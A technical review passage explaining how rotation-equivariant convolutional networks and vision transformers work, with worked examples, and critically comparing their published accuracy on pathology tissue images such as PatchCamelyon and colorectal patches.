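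Other researchers have assumed the opposite about medical images. *Multi-Instance Multi-Scale CNN for Medical Image Classification* (2019) notes that similar-looking patterns often appear in different sizes, and describes a network that looks for the same pattern at several scales. In most of its tests, this network was more accurate than five others. Both views can be right because they concern different objects. A small tumour and a large one can be the same disease, so a network that detects tumours should recognise both. But the size of the nuclei inside a tumour is evidence of what kind of tumour it is.

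Preparing the images can remove information about nuclear size before they reach a network. When software cuts out single nuclei and resizes each one to a standard width, small and large nuclei fill the frame equally. *Scale dependant layer for self-supervised nuclei encoding* (2022) proposes a convolution layer designed to avoid this problem.

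## How do rotation-equivariant convolutional networks work, and what did they achieve on tissue?

Prediction instability can be removed exactly for quarter turns, but not for enlargement. A rotation-equivariant CNN applies every filter in several orientations and keeps track of which orientation produced each response. Rotating the image by a quarter turn changes only where the network stores these responses, so pooling over the orientations at the end gives the same answer. On tissue, these networks have usually been a few percentage points more accurate than ordinary CNNs with the same number of weights. The guarantee does not cover angles between quarter turns, and most tissue sections lie on their glass slides at such angles.

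Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced the design in 2016, and two years later they applied it to lymph node slides with Veeling and colleagues.

### Turning the filter as well as sliding it

An ordinary convolution slides a filter ψ over an image f. Its response at position x is

(f ∗ ψ)(x) = Σ f(y) ψ(y − x),

summed over all pixels y. In a real network the sum also runs over the colour channels or feature maps, which the formulas here leave out.

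The first layer of an equivariant network, the lifting layer, turns the filter as well as sliding it. Let g stand for a turn r followed by a shift to position x. The reverse movement takes pixel y to r⁻¹(y − x), and the response is

(f ∗ ψ)(g) = Σ f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y).

With no turn, this is the ordinary convolution. With all four quarter-turn positions, each filter produces four maps from one set of weights.

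Take a patch of three by three pixels with a bright left column (1) and everything else dark (0), and an edge filter with columns +1, 0 and −1. The bright column lies under the +1 column, so the response is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Turn the filter 90 degrees clockwise and its rows, from top to bottom, become +1, 0 and −1. The bright column now meets one weight of each kind, and they add up to 0. The other two turns give −3 and 0. If the patch then makes a clockwise quarter turn, its top row is bright, and the same four filters respond like this:

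| Filter turned clockwise by | Side with the +1 weights | Response, left column bright | Response, top row bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | left | 3 | 0 |
| 90° | top | 0 | 3 |
| 180° | right | −3 | 0 |
| 270° | bottom | 0 | −3 |

An ordinary CNN has only the filter in the first row, so its response drops from 3 to 0 after the turn. The lifting layer gives (3, 0, −3, 0) before the turn and (0, 3, 0, −3) after it. These are the same four numbers shifted by one place, so their maximum is 3 both times.

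This holds for any image and any filter. Let u be a quarter turn and uf the turned image, whose pixel at y has the value that f had at u⁻¹y. Then, writing z for u⁻¹y,

(uf ∗ ψ)(g) = Σ f(u⁻¹y) ψ(g⁻¹y) = Σ f(z) ψ(g⁻¹uz) = (f ∗ ψ)(u⁻¹g).

The response at g in the rotated image equals the response at u⁻¹g in the original. The middle step replaces a sum over y with a sum over z, which works because a 90-degree rotation, unlike a 30-degree one, moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel.

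### Filters that read orientations

The next layer receives four maps per filter instead of one, so its own filters need a separate grid of weights for each incoming orientation. To turn such a filter, the network has to do two things at once: rotate each grid, and move the grids along by one orientation. The formula for this group convolution looks like the previous one,

(F ∗ Ψ)(g) = Σ F(h) Ψ(g⁻¹h),

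but h now runs over all positions and all orientations.

The example shows why the grids have to move along. Most CNNs set negative responses to zero after each layer, which leaves (3, 0, 0, 0) for the original patch and (0, 3, 0, 0) for the turned one. Let the second filter be a single pixel wide, so that only its orientation weights matter, and let them be (2, 1, 0, 0). Its four turned copies have these weights moved along by zero, one, two and three places:

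- (2, 1, 0, 0) responds 6 to the original patch and 3 to the turned one
- (0, 2, 1, 0) responds 0 and 6
- (0, 0, 2, 1) responds 0 and 0
- (1, 0, 0, 2) responds 3 and 0

The original patch therefore gives (6, 0, 0, 3) and the turned patch gives (3, 6, 0, 0). These are again the same numbers shifted by one place, so the maximum is 6 for both. If all four copies had kept the weights in their initial order, each would have given 6 for the original patch and 3 for the turned one, and the network would be as sensitive to rotation as an ordinary CNN.

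Keeping the orientations separate also lets the network detect how parts of the tissue are oriented relative to one another. In a healthy gland, the long nuclei around the central opening mostly point towards it. A group convolution can respond to two edges at right angles whichever way the pair points. A network that took the maximum over orientations straight after the first layer would detect both edges but lose the angle between them.

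After the last group convolution, the network pools over orientations, taking the maximum or the mean at each position. This produces an ordinary two-dimensional feature map that rotates with the image. Lafarge and colleagues used the maximum for dividing cells and nuclei, and the mean for tumour patches. To predict a single label for an image, the network also pools over positions.

Standard batch normalisation rescales each feature map with its own learned factor and offset. If the four orientations of one filter had different factors, rotating the image by a quarter turn would change the size of the responses. Equivariant networks therefore use one factor and one offset for all the orientations of a filter.

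### Sets of turns, weights and arithmetic

A set of movements is a group if it contains the combination of any two of its movements and a movement that undoes each one. The group p4 contains shifts and quarter turns, and p4m adds mirror images, so a filter has four orientations in p4 and eight in p4m. SE(2) is the group of all shifts and turns through any angle. Lafarge and colleagues write SE(2,N) for the version with N evenly spaced angles, so SE(2,4) is the same as p4. Liu and colleagues followed the same sequence of lifting, group convolution and pooling for three-dimensional brain scans, using the 60 rotations that map an icosahedron onto itself.

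In a group convolution with N orientations, each filter has N times as many weights as an ordinary filter, since it has one grid per incoming orientation. To compare networks fairly, researchers cut the number of filters by about √N. Lafarge and colleagues' ordinary network for detecting dividing cells had 16 filters in its early layers, and the version with eight orientations had 8. Both networks had about 34,000 weights.

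Rotation-equivariant networks need fewer weights but not less computation. They use every weight N times at each position, once per orientation, so a network with eight orientations does about eight times as many multiplications as an ordinary network with the same number of weights. Test-time averaging over eight copies of a patch takes the same amount of computation, but the rotation-equivariant network makes every layer equivariant, not only the final answer. Its early layers respond equally to a gland and to the same gland rotated in place while its neighbours stay fixed.

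### Lymph node slides

Veeling and colleagues built their network on DenseNet, a CNN in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They replaced every convolution with a group convolution and compared this network with ordinary versions on PatchCamelyon, their collection of lymph node patches. The ordinary networks in the table were trained on randomly rotated and mirrored patches.

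| Network | Maps per layer | Weights | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p4m | 64 | 119,000 | 89.8% | 0.963 |
| p4m, fewer maps | 24 | 19,000 | 89.3% | 0.958 |
| p4 | 48 | 125,000 | 89.0% | 0.945 |
| Ordinary | 24 | 128,000 | 88.1% | 0.951 |
| Ordinary, more maps | 64 | 902,000 | 87.2% | 0.946 |

The p4m network correctly classified about 560 more of the 32,768 test patches than the ordinary network of similar size, a gap of 1.7 points. The small p4m network is stronger evidence, since it beat the ordinary network with about a seventh of its weights. Giving the ordinary network as many maps as the p4m network made it worse, so a shortage of maps does not explain its lower accuracy. Some caution is warranted because the p4 network was more accurate than the ordinary network but had a lower AUC, and Veeling and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated training runs, which would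 show how much of a difference this small is due to chance.

The second test used whole slides from Camelyon16, a public competition in finding tumour deposits in lymph nodes. The score is the share of deposits found, averaged over several permitted rates of false alarms per slide. The p4m network scored 84.0 (95 per cent interval 75.5 to 91.5) and the ordinary one 81.7 (72.1 to 90.3), so the intervals mostly overlap. Both networks were tested on the same 130 slides, so a paired comparison might have distinguished them better than two independent intervals, but Veeling and colleagues do not report one.

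They also trained on fewer slides and concluded that equivariance helps more when data are scarce. The lead over the ordinary network was 2.3 points with all the slides, 1.5 with half, 1.6 with a quarter and 5.3 with an eighth. Only the increase from a quarter to an eighth fits that conclusion, and the intervals at an eighth were about 28 points wide.

On BreakHis, a small set of breast tissue images, the p4m network reached 96.1 per cent accuracy (standard deviation 3.2) and the ordinary network 93.5 per cent (standard deviation 4.7), after both had first trained on Camelyon16. The equivariant network did better in all three comparisons, but only PatchCamelyon is large enough to reliably detect a difference of two points.

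### How many orientations are enough?

In the more careful experiment, Lafarge and colleagues trained networks with 1, 4, 8 and 16 orientations on three tasks. They kept the number of weights roughly equal across the networks for each task and repeated every training run three times from different random starting points. They trained all the networks, including the ordinary ones, on images rotated by random quarter turns.

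| Task | Score | Ordinary CNN | Eight orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dividing cells | F1 | 0.556 | 0.626 |
| Outlining nuclei | F1 | 0.754 | 0.771 |
| Recognising tumour patches | Accuracy | 0.863 | 0.892 |

For dividing cells, the gain of 0.070 was more than four times the standard deviation between runs (about 0.016), and for tumour patches it was about seven times. That standard deviation does not measure differences between patients, and the test set for dividing cells came from only 11 patients. Even with four orientations, the rotation-equivariant network beat the ordinary CNN with test-time averaging on all three tasks.

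On tumour patches, the ordinary network stopped improving once it had a quarter of the training data, while the equivariant networks kept improving with more. Equivariant networks trained on a quarter of the data were also more accurate than the ordinary network trained on all of it. Lafarge and colleagues did not see the ordinary network plateau on the other two tasks, where the training sets were much smaller.

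With sixteen orientations, performance dropped below the eight-orientation level on every task. Lafarge and colleagues suspect this happened because they kept the number of weights fixed. In the network that detects dividing cells, sixteen orientations left room for only 6 filters in the early layers, compared with 16 in the ordinary network, and 6 may be too few to describe a cell even when the network rotates them. The team did not test this explanation by giving the network more weights.

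### Filters at 45 degrees

Using eight orientations requires turning filters by 45 degrees, which does not map the pixel grid onto itself. Lafarge and colleagues filled in the turned filters by bilinear interpolation, the same method that software uses to rotate images. For example, the weight one pixel across and one pixel up in the turned filter corresponds to a point 1.41 pixels out along an axis of the original. That point falls between two weights, so the software mixes 59 per cent of the weight at one pixel with 41 per cent of the weight at two. The turned copy is therefore slightly blurred and responds a little differently from the original.

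Steerable filters avoid the blur. Take a filter whose weights around a ring follow cos φ, where φ is the direction from the centre. It responds to edges. Turned by an angle θ, it becomes

cos(φ − θ) = cos θ · cos φ + sin θ · sin φ,

so the turned filter is a mixture of two fixed filters. At 30 degrees, it is 0.87 of the first plus 0.5 of the second, and the formula involves no interpolation.

Graham, Epstein and Rajpoot (2020), in *Dense Steerable Filter CNNs for Exploiting Rotational Symmetry in Histology Images*, built filters from a whole family of such patterns,

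ψ(r, φ) = real part of Σ wⱼₖ · exp(−(r − j)² / 2σ²) · e^(ikφ),

where r is the distance from the centre. The exponential picks out a soft ring at radius j, and k sets how many times the pattern repeats around that ring. Training adjusts only the weights wⱼₖ, and turning the filter by θ multiplies each term by e^(−ikθ).

The filter loses fine detail because a ring of radius one passes through only eight pixels, too few to hold a pattern that repeats many times around it. Graham and colleagues therefore allowed no repeats at the centre, up to two at radius one, three at radius two and two at radius three. A filter seven pixels wide then combines 11 patterns using at most 22 adjustable parameters, compared with 49 for an unconstrained filter of the same width.

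They compared the options using networks with similar numbers of weights. They measured AUC on tumour patches from PatchCamelyon, F1 per gland on colorectal cancer, and panoptic quality on nuclei from several organs. Panoptic quality combines how well a network finds each nucleus with how well it matches the outline, and its maximum is 1.

| Task | Filters | 1 orientation | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
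| Tumour patches | Free | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| | Steerable | 0.963 | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.969 |
| Glands | Free | 0.793 | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| | Steerable | 0.811 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.855 |
| Nuclei | Free | 0.447 | 0.490 | 0.519 | 0.534 |
| | Steerable | 0.510 | 0.542 | 0.543 | 0.558 |

Steerable filters outperformed freely learned ones at every number of orientations tested, and most of the gain from extra orientations came with the first four. Networks with one orientation rotate no filters and have no built-in equivariance, so they show the effect of steerable filters alone. In these networks, switching to steerable filters brought two thirds of the total gain on tumour patches, more than half on nuclei and about a quarter on glands. Some of the improvement credited to equivariance in these comparisons therefore comes from using smooth filters with fewer parameters. The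 table has one value per network, so differences of a few thousandths between eight and twelve orientations may be due to chance.

Graham and colleagues also tested two other designs on the tumour patches. Harmonic networks limit each filter to a single repeat number k, which makes them equivariant to every angle, at least before sampling on the pixel grid. They scored 0.934 and 0.939, below the ordinary CNN, so limiting the filters hurt performance more than the symmetry helped. Vector field networks keep only the strength and direction of the strongest orientation after each layer, and reached 0.953 at best, barely above the ordinary CNN. The designs that kept all the orientations through to the end did better than either.

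Their final network, DSF-CNN, combined steerable filters in eight orientations with DenseNet-style dense connections. It reached an AUC of 0.975 on PatchCamelyon, compared with 0.963 for the p4m network of Veeling and colleagues, but it had 2.2 million weights and the p4m network had 119,000. On nuclei, DSF-CNN scored 0.600 and a specialised network called HoVer-Net scored 0.597. On glands, DSF-CNN scored 0.874 and two specialised networks scored 0.869. DSF-CNN matched the specialised networks on both tasks with 3.7 million weights, compared with their 55 to 83 million.

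### Filters with no direction at all

Another way to make a convolution rotation-equivariant is to use rotationally symmetric filters. Rotating such a filter leaves it unchanged, so rotating the image rotates the feature map by the same angle. The network needs no orientation channels or group convolution.

Du, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GMR-Conv*, built such filters from soft rings. The weight at distance r from the centre is

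K(r) = Σ wᵢ · exp(−(r − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²),

with the rings spaced evenly from the centre to the edge. A filter nine pixels wide has five rings, so training sets five ring weights instead of 81 separate ones. It also adjusts the ring widths σᵢ, which all the filters in a layer share.

Earlier ring filters failed because they were small and hard-edged. A 3×3 filter has only a centre, four neighbours at distance 1 and four corners at distance 1.41, and after a 45-degree turn the corners land where the grid has no pixels. Du and colleagues used wide filters, blurred the rings into one another and set the corners of each filter to zero to make it nearly round. Adding more rings gave worse results on rotated images, because the narrower rings again had hard edges.

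Sharing the rings also saves time. The layer first filters each input map with the five ring patterns, then mixes the results with the learned weights. For a filter nine pixels wide between layers of 128 maps, this takes about a tenth of the multiplications of an ordinary convolution. Du and colleagues timed a thousand passes at 0.69 seconds, against 2.35 for an ordinary layer and about 105 for a group convolution. Group convolution would be faster in practice, because the test gave it 128 maps for each orientation, and a network with the same number of weights would have far fewer.

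Ring filters lose information about direction. In the three-by-three example, let a be a ring filter's weight for the four corners and b its weight for the four pixels between them. A bright left column gives 2a + b, and so does a bright top row, as equivariance requires. A bright right column also gives 2a + b, so the output at that position does not distinguish left from right. Any two bright corners with any one bright pixel between corners give the same result. Neighbouring positions in the output map still record the arrangement, but pooling merges those positions. Du and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest designs that pass the unpooled maps directly to the output, as networks for outlining nuclei often do.

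Du and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on PatchCamelyon tissue patches without rotated images and tested it at 36 angles, 10 degrees apart. The memory figures come from training on colorectal patches.

| Network | Weights | Training memory | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, average over 36 angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.2 million | 3.4 GB | 84.8% | 75.3% |
| Group convolution, quarter turns | 11.2 million | 22.8 GB | 86.4% | 78.7% |
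| Steerable, eight then four orientations | 10.8 million | 20.9 GB | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| GMR-Conv | 3.9 million | 6.2 GB | 85.9% | 84.9% |

The loss of direction did not visibly hurt performance on these patches. However, the gap at rotated angles overstates the method's advantage, because a developer would normally train on rotated images. With random rotation in training, the ordinary network reached 84.2 per cent over the 36 angles, within a point of GMR-Conv trained without it. GMR-Conv trained on rotated images reached 85.4 per cent, a lead of 1.2 points. GMR-Conv was also ahead on rotated colorectal patches.

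Other designs lost some accuracy on upright images in return for steadier results at other angles. When Du and colleagues put their filters into a 121-layer DenseNet, accuracy on upright patches fell from 83.9 to 81.1 per cent. On nuclei in frozen sections, GMR-Conv's Dice score (overlap with the true outlines, out of 100) was 79.8 on upright images and 79.2 after rotation, while an ordinary network's fell from 80.3 to 77.7.

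### Where the guarantee stops

The table also shows that an equivariant network can lose accuracy at angles outside its group. The group-convolution network was the most accurate of the four on upright patches, but it lost almost 8 points on average over the 36 angles. Its symmetry is exact only at the four angles that are quarter turns. At the others it depends on what it learned in training, and without rotated training images it had learned little about them. The curves that Lafarge and colleagues plotted for their four-orientation network also repeat every 90 degrees but vary in between.

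Adding more orientations narrows the gaps but does not close them. Even steerable filters, which rotate without error, do not solve the problem, because the proof that rotation only rearranges the responses requires every pixel to land on another pixel. A nucleus scanned at 0 degrees and again at 45 falls on different pixels. Lafarge and colleagues attribute the remaining variation in their networks to the interpolated filters and the pooling layers.

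Pooling can break equivariance even for quarter turns. Veeling and colleagues treat pooling as equivariant under p4m, but Edixhoven and colleagues proved that this holds only if the pooling windows leave no strip over at one edge. Convolutions that move two or more pixels at a time have the same weakness. Du and colleagues recommend moving every filter one pixel at a time, then shrinking the map with a separate pooling layer.

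Many CNNs pad each feature map with zeros so that convolution doesn't shrink it. This padding preserves equivariance to quarter turns on a square map, but it creates an artificial edge, and responses near that edge depend on where the patch was cut. Veeling and colleagues removed the padding. Their maps shrink slightly with every layer, but each prediction depends only on the tissue beneath and around it. This also lets the software reuse calculations between neighbouring patches, which cut the time to map a whole slide from hours to about two minutes.

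Lafarge and colleagues masked their filters to a circle, because the corner weights of a square filter turned by 45 degrees would fall outside the grid. Image patches are also square, so even a perfectly rotation-equivariant network receives different tissue in each patch when the section lies at a different angle.

### Recent uses in pathology

Few recent studies apply equivariant CNNs to new pathology tasks. One of them, *Equivariant Imaging Biomarkers for Robust Unsupervised Segmentation of Histopathology* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025), uses ring-shaped filters to divide prostate tissue into regions without labels from pathologists. It comes from the Yale group behind GMR-Conv.

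The team trained an 18-layer network, SRENet, to sort colorectal patches into nine tissue types. They then ran it on 50 prostate samples, half for fitting and half for testing, and extracted its internal feature maps. A clustering program sorted the positions in each map into three groups with similar features. The groups were not labelled as tumour or otherwise, so the test measured only whether a position stayed in the same group when the sample was rotated. The team rotated each test image in steps of 30 degrees, clustered it again and rotated the result back.

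When the team fitted the groups on the 25 training samples, agreement between the 12 rotated versions was 0.90 for SRENet, 0.85 for a steerable network and 0.82 for an ordinary one, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. When they fitted the groups on each test image separately, the steerable network scored 0.80, slightly below the ordinary one. The steerable network's symmetry covers quarter turns, which make up only four of the 12 angles.

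High agreement does not mean the regions are correct. SRENet's agreement rose to 0.92 with two groups instead of three and fell to 0.88 with four, because fewer groups leave fewer ways to disagree. The team also compared the features with pathologists' grades and reported an overlap of 0.91 for SRENet and 0.82 to 0.83 for the other two networks. For this comparison, they fitted a simple classifier on labelled points from the same test images, which makes the task easier than grading a new patient. None of the three networks was trained on rotated images, and the team left a comparison with augmented CNNs for future work.

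The other recent test sets an equivariant CNN beside the models that most pathology groups now use. In their 2026 study of test-time averaging with nine foundation models, Chen and colleagues (a different team) also trained a p4m-type network with 12 million weights from scratch. They report balanced accuracy on the four patch collections:

| Patch collection | Equivariant CNN | Foundation models, average | Foundation models, range |
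|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA-UT, 31 tissue classes | 69.6% | 73.8% | 57.9–79.4% |
| NCT-CRC-HE-100K, colours standardised | 94.3% | 94.0% | 91.6–95.5% |
| NCT-CRC-HE-NoNorm, colours as scanned | 72.6% | 86.9% | 76.4–94.4% |
| MHIST, polyps | 72.3% | 77.3% | 59.0–86.7% |

The equivariant network, trained on 100,000 colorectal patches, was competitive when their colours were standardised. With the original scanned colours, it scored below every foundation model. Rotation equivariance does not protect against stain changes, and the foundation models were trained on images with far more varied colours. On polyps, with 2,175 training patches, the equivariant network scored five points below the average. Chen and colleagues call the comparison uncontrolled because the networks differ in design, size and training, and the equivariant one was run only once on the unstandardised colours.

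The network was more stable than the foundation models. Its embeddings of the eight turned and mirrored versions of a patch were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.999, compared with 0.953 for the foundation models. Test-time averaging changed its balanced accuracy by less than 0.2 points on every collection, and the average change was zero. An exactly invariant network would have shown no change on any collection, so some small asymmetry remained. Chen and colleagues do not identify the cause, which could be pooling windows that miss a strip at one edge or rounding in the arithmetic.

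## Can vision transformers be given the same guarantee?

Researchers have built vision transformers that give the same answer, apart from rounding, when a patch is rotated 90 degrees or mirrored. At the angles in between, these networks are more stable than ordinary transformers but have no proven guarantee. Pathology models rarely use these designs. Of the nine foundation models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026, eight are standard vision transformers, and the ninth, CTransPath, is a Swin transformer, which restricts attention to small windows of the image.

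### What has to turn with the image

A quarter turn changes both the output of the tile projection and the position code that each tile receives. The attention step is less of a problem. For tiles i and j with vectors zᵢ and zⱼ, it computes a score

aᵢⱼ = (Qzᵢ) · (Kzⱼ),

where Q and K are tables of learned weights. It then rescales the scores so that each tile's add up to 1, and uses them as weights in a sum over all tiles. The formula contains nothing about where a tile lies. Romero and Cordonnier (2020), in *Group Equivariant Stand-Alone Self-Attention For Vision*, prove that shuffling the tiles therefore only shuffles the output, and a quarter turn is one kind of shuffle. Position codes destroy this property.

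One repair is to give the same code to all tiles that a quarter turn exchanges, as *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* does (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The four corners of the grid then share a code, and a grid of 16 by 16 tiles needs 64 codes instead of 256. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser rule that allows the corners to have different codes, as long as each code changes into the next the same way a tile's own vector changes under a quarter turn.

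### Attention over positions and orientations

Romero and Cordonnier started from relative position codes, which depend on the offset between two positions. Shifting the image leaves these offsets unchanged, but rotating it does not, because the neighbour on the right becomes, for example, the neighbour below. Their first layer computes attention several times, each time with the offsets rotated by a different angle. This gives each position one vector per orientation, much as the lifting layer of a group-convolution network gives several maps per filter. In later layers, attention runs across both positions and orientations. The codes come from a function that accepts any offset, so rotating them by 45 degrees needs no interpolation.

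The later layers need a code that also covers orientation, and Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *E(2)-Equivariant Vision Transformer*, proposed a new one for their network, GE-ViT. With four orientations numbered 0 to 3, let a be the orientation of the vector that the layer is updating, b that of the vector it draws on, and c that of the output. Apart from the turned offset, the code depends only on

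2a − b − c, counted in a circle of four.

A quarter turn of the patch raises a, b and c by one each. The expression changes by 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the code stays the same. When Xu and colleagues compared the internal maps of upright and turned images, the average error was about 0.00001 for GE-ViT and 0.1 for the earlier network.

The accuracy figures are less clear. On the lymph node patches of PatchCamelyon, GE-ViT scored 82.7 per cent with four orientations and 83.8 per cent with eight, against 80.1 per cent for a version without rotation symmetry. The earlier network scored 79.4 and 82.3 per cent when Xu and colleagues reran it. But Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, list 83.4 and 83.6 per cent for that same earlier design, so the new code may not have improved accuracy. All these scores are well below the 89.8 per cent that Veeling and colleagues reached with a p4m CNN.

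These networks also scale badly to large images, because they treat every pixel as a separate position. A patch 96 pixels wide has 9,216 pixels, which gives 36,864 pixel-orientation pairs if the network uses four orientations. Full attention among these pairs would need about 1.4 billion scores per layer, so Xu and colleagues restricted each pixel's attention to a small neighbourhood. Even so, a later attempt to run GE-ViT on colorectal patches 224 pixels wide required 89.6 GB of memory before training could start.

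### Changing only the tile projection

That attempt came from Chen and colleagues at Yale, a different team from the one that tested the nine foundation models. *Equi-ViT* leaves attention unchanged but replaces the tile projection, which in a standard transformer is a single filter as wide as the tile, here 16 pixels. The replacement is two layers of GMR-Conv, the same group's soft-ring filters, with widths of 6 and 11 pixels that together span 16 (6 + 11 − 1). Ring filters have no direction, so a tile should give the same vector after a quarter turn. When the team rotated images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and compared matching tiles, the vectors were almost identical. A standard transformer's vectors were often unrelated, and some pointed in opposite directions.

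The main experiment used 100,000 colorectal patches in nine tissue classes, each 224 pixels wide at 0.5 mpp. The Yale team trained seven networks for ten passes through the data, without rotated or mirrored images. They tested the networks on separate patches, first as supplied and then rotated in steps of 10 degrees.

| Network | Weights | Training memory | Accuracy, upright | Accuracy, turned (mean ± standard deviation over angles) |
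|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an ordinary CNN | 11.2 million | 3.4 GB | 93.7% | 87.3 ± 5.1% |
| Steerable CNN | 10.8 million | 20.9 GB | 93.8% | 92.5 ± 3.5% |
| GMR-Conv CNN | 3.9 million | 6.2 GB | 95.6% | 95.2 ± 0.2% |
| Standard transformer | 85 million | 10.8 GB | 88.2% | 83.1 ± 6.9% |
| Transformer, two ordinary filter layers | 87 million | 11.0 GB | 84.8% | 77.6 ± 7.3% |
| Transformer, discrete-rotation filters | 94 million | 28.4 GB | 85.5% | 74.5 ± 5.1% |
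| Equi-ViT | 86 million | 10.9 GB | 87.0% | 86.8 ± 0.6% |

Equi-ViT was by far the steadiest transformer and needed almost no extra memory, but it was 1.2 points less accurate than the standard one on upright patches. That difference could be chance, since the table gives one result per network and its standard deviations measure variation across angles, not across repeated training runs. The true loss of accuracy could also be larger, because the Yale team tried six combinations of ring filters and reported the best as their main result. The other five scored between 81.3 and 86.2 per cent on upright patches. With a single ring filter 16 pixels wide, accuracy fell from 84.4 to 74.3 per cent when the images were rotated, so removing direction from the filter was not enough by itself.

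Training without rotated images enlarges the gap between the standard transformer and Equi-ViT. In the earlier GMR-Conv study, training with random rotation brought an ordinary CNN to within a point of the ring-filter network on lymph node patches. The Yale team did not test random rotation in the same way on transformers.

The upright column may also be closer to hospital conditions than it looks. Tissue in the supplied patches already lies at arbitrary angles, so turning the whole test set by 90 degrees should barely change a network's overall accuracy, even if its predictions for individual patches change. Much of the standard transformer's five-point loss therefore probably comes from software rotation at other angles, which blurs the image and leaves empty corners. The Yale team do not describe how they filled those corners.

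The GMR-Conv CNN beat every transformer by at least seven points with less than a twentieth of the weights. The Yale team attribute this to the transformers' need for data, because they have to learn spatial structure that is built into a CNN. Foundation models get that data through pretraining. On the same patch collection, simple classifiers built on the nine foundation models averaged 94.0 per cent balanced accuracy. For a transformer, the amount of training data mattered more here than the symmetry of its first layer.

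The discrete-rotation version used 2.6 times as much memory as Equi-ViT and lost 11 points when the images were rotated, the most of any network. The Yale team attributes the drop to the version's restriction to angles such as quarter turns. Another possible cause is that its filters keep a separate response for each orientation, and a quarter turn shifts these responses by one position. The ordinary attention layers that follow are not designed to account for this shift, so they would receive the same numbers in the wrong positions.

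Equi-ViT avoids that problem but still has no exact guarantee, because it keeps the ordinary position codes, which change when a tile moves. Its small variation between angles was measured on one collection of patches and might be larger on other tissue. The Yale team suggest trying codes based on distance from the centre next.

### Doing without position codes

REViT has no explicit position codes. Zaheer and colleagues borrowed an idea from an earlier design, the convolutional vision transformer, which applies small convolutions before attention. Each vector then describes a position together with its neighbours, so the local arrangement of the tissue survives without a code. In REViT these are group convolutions, and a lifting layer comes first. Let Q(x, h) be the vector that corresponds to Qzᵢ above, at position x and orientation h. If the patch makes a quarter turn u, the new vector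 is

Q′(x, h) = Q(u⁻¹x, u⁻¹h),

and the vectors that correspond to Kzⱼ move in the same way. Every score is a product of two vectors that have moved together, so the scores are the same numbers in new places. The weighted sums move with them.

| Network on PatchCamelyon | Symmetry | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REViT | shifts only | 94,000 | 86.4% |
| REViT | p4 | 94,000 | 90.4% |
| REViT | p4m | 94,000 | 90.8% |
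| Romero and Cordonnier's attention | p4m | 206,000 | 84.8% |
| Group-convolution CNN | p4m | 124,000 | 88.4% |
| Group-convolution CNN with attention | p4m | 141,000 | 89.1% |

REViT's lead over equivariant CNNs is smaller than it appears in the table. It is only about one point ahead of Veeling and colleagues' p4m network, and Zaheer and colleagues do not report how much their results vary across repeated training runs.

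REViT was compared with rotation augmentation on handwritten digits and everyday photographs, but not on tissue. On rotated digits, augmentation raised an ordinary transformer's score from 81.3 to 91.7 per cent, and REViT with eight orientations reached 98.0 per cent. But REViT without any rotation symmetry already scored 96.0 per cent, so about two thirds of its lead over the augmented transformer came from other parts of the design. On the photographs, a p4m version of REViT with 18 million weights scored 79.3 per cent, against 72.1 per cent for an augmented transformer with 22 million.

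Zaheer and colleagues also counted changed predictions on 1,024 PatchCamelyon patches. None of the predictions from the p4 and p4m versions of REViT changed under the transformations in their groups, while an ordinary transformer trained without rotation augmentation changed 5.8 per cent of its predictions under quarter turns. With random angles and mirroring, REViT kept 97.0 per cent of its predictions and the ordinary transformer 85.4 per cent. This is one of the few direct counts of changed predictions at arbitrary angles, but the figures are averages over digits, everyday photographs and tissue.

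PatchCamelyon patches are large for this kind of network, so the researchers also trained versions whose first layer halved the width of the image. The exact result no longer held for these versions, which changed about 0.5 per cent of their predictions even under quarter turns. Edixhoven and colleagues found the same weakness in CNN layers that shrink their input. Fu and colleagues avoid it in transformers by turning the feature map back to a standard position for each orientation, shrinking it and turning it forward again, so the sampling grid turns with the image.

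REViT's computation grows in proportion to the number of orientations. On the digits, versions with about 44,000 weights needed 29 million multiplications and additions without rotation symmetry, 116 million with four orientations and 233 million with eight. Memory rose from 9 to 72 MB. Zaheer and colleagues consider this an obstacle where speed matters.

### The cost at foundation-model size

REViT needs a lot of computation because it keeps the number of weights fixed and uses each weight several times. If it had kept the length of the vectors fixed instead, symmetry could have reduced the computation. A large transformer spends most of its time in linear layers, which multiply a vector of C numbers by a C × C table of weights.

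*Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) studies the simplest case, mirroring. Half the numbers in each feature vector stay the same when the image is mirrored, and the other half change sign. An equivariant linear layer can't mix the halves, because the sum of a number from each would neither stay the same nor change sign. The C × C weight matrix therefore reduces to two C/2 × C/2 blocks, which halves the weights and multiplications.

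Nordström and colleagues extended this to all eight turned and mirrored positions. The vector now splits into five types, four with C/8 numbers each and one with C/2 numbers that change in pairs. The layer needs

4 × (C/8)² + 2 × (C/4)² = 3C²/16

multiplications, which is 5.33 times fewer than C². For a vector of 1,280 numbers, the count falls from about 1.64 million to 307,000.

They tested the idea on a transformer with 632 million weights, the same size as Virchow. In their version, half of the layers were equivariant, and the rest were ordinary layers that worked on features already unaffected by quarter turns and mirroring. This version had 362 million weights, needed 62 per cent of the computation and processed images about 15 per cent faster. Its accuracy on everyday photographs was 84.7 per cent, against 84.6 for the standard transformer. Random quarter turns of the test photographs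 lowered the standard transformer's accuracy by 12.6 points but did not lower the invariant version's.

Speed improved by less than the reduction in operations would suggest because smaller tables leave the processor waiting for data. The delay matters less as models grow. If every layer were equivariant, the measured speed-up would be 1.47 times at Virchow's size and 3.54 times for a transformer with 22 billion weights, though Nordström and colleagues did not train a model that large.

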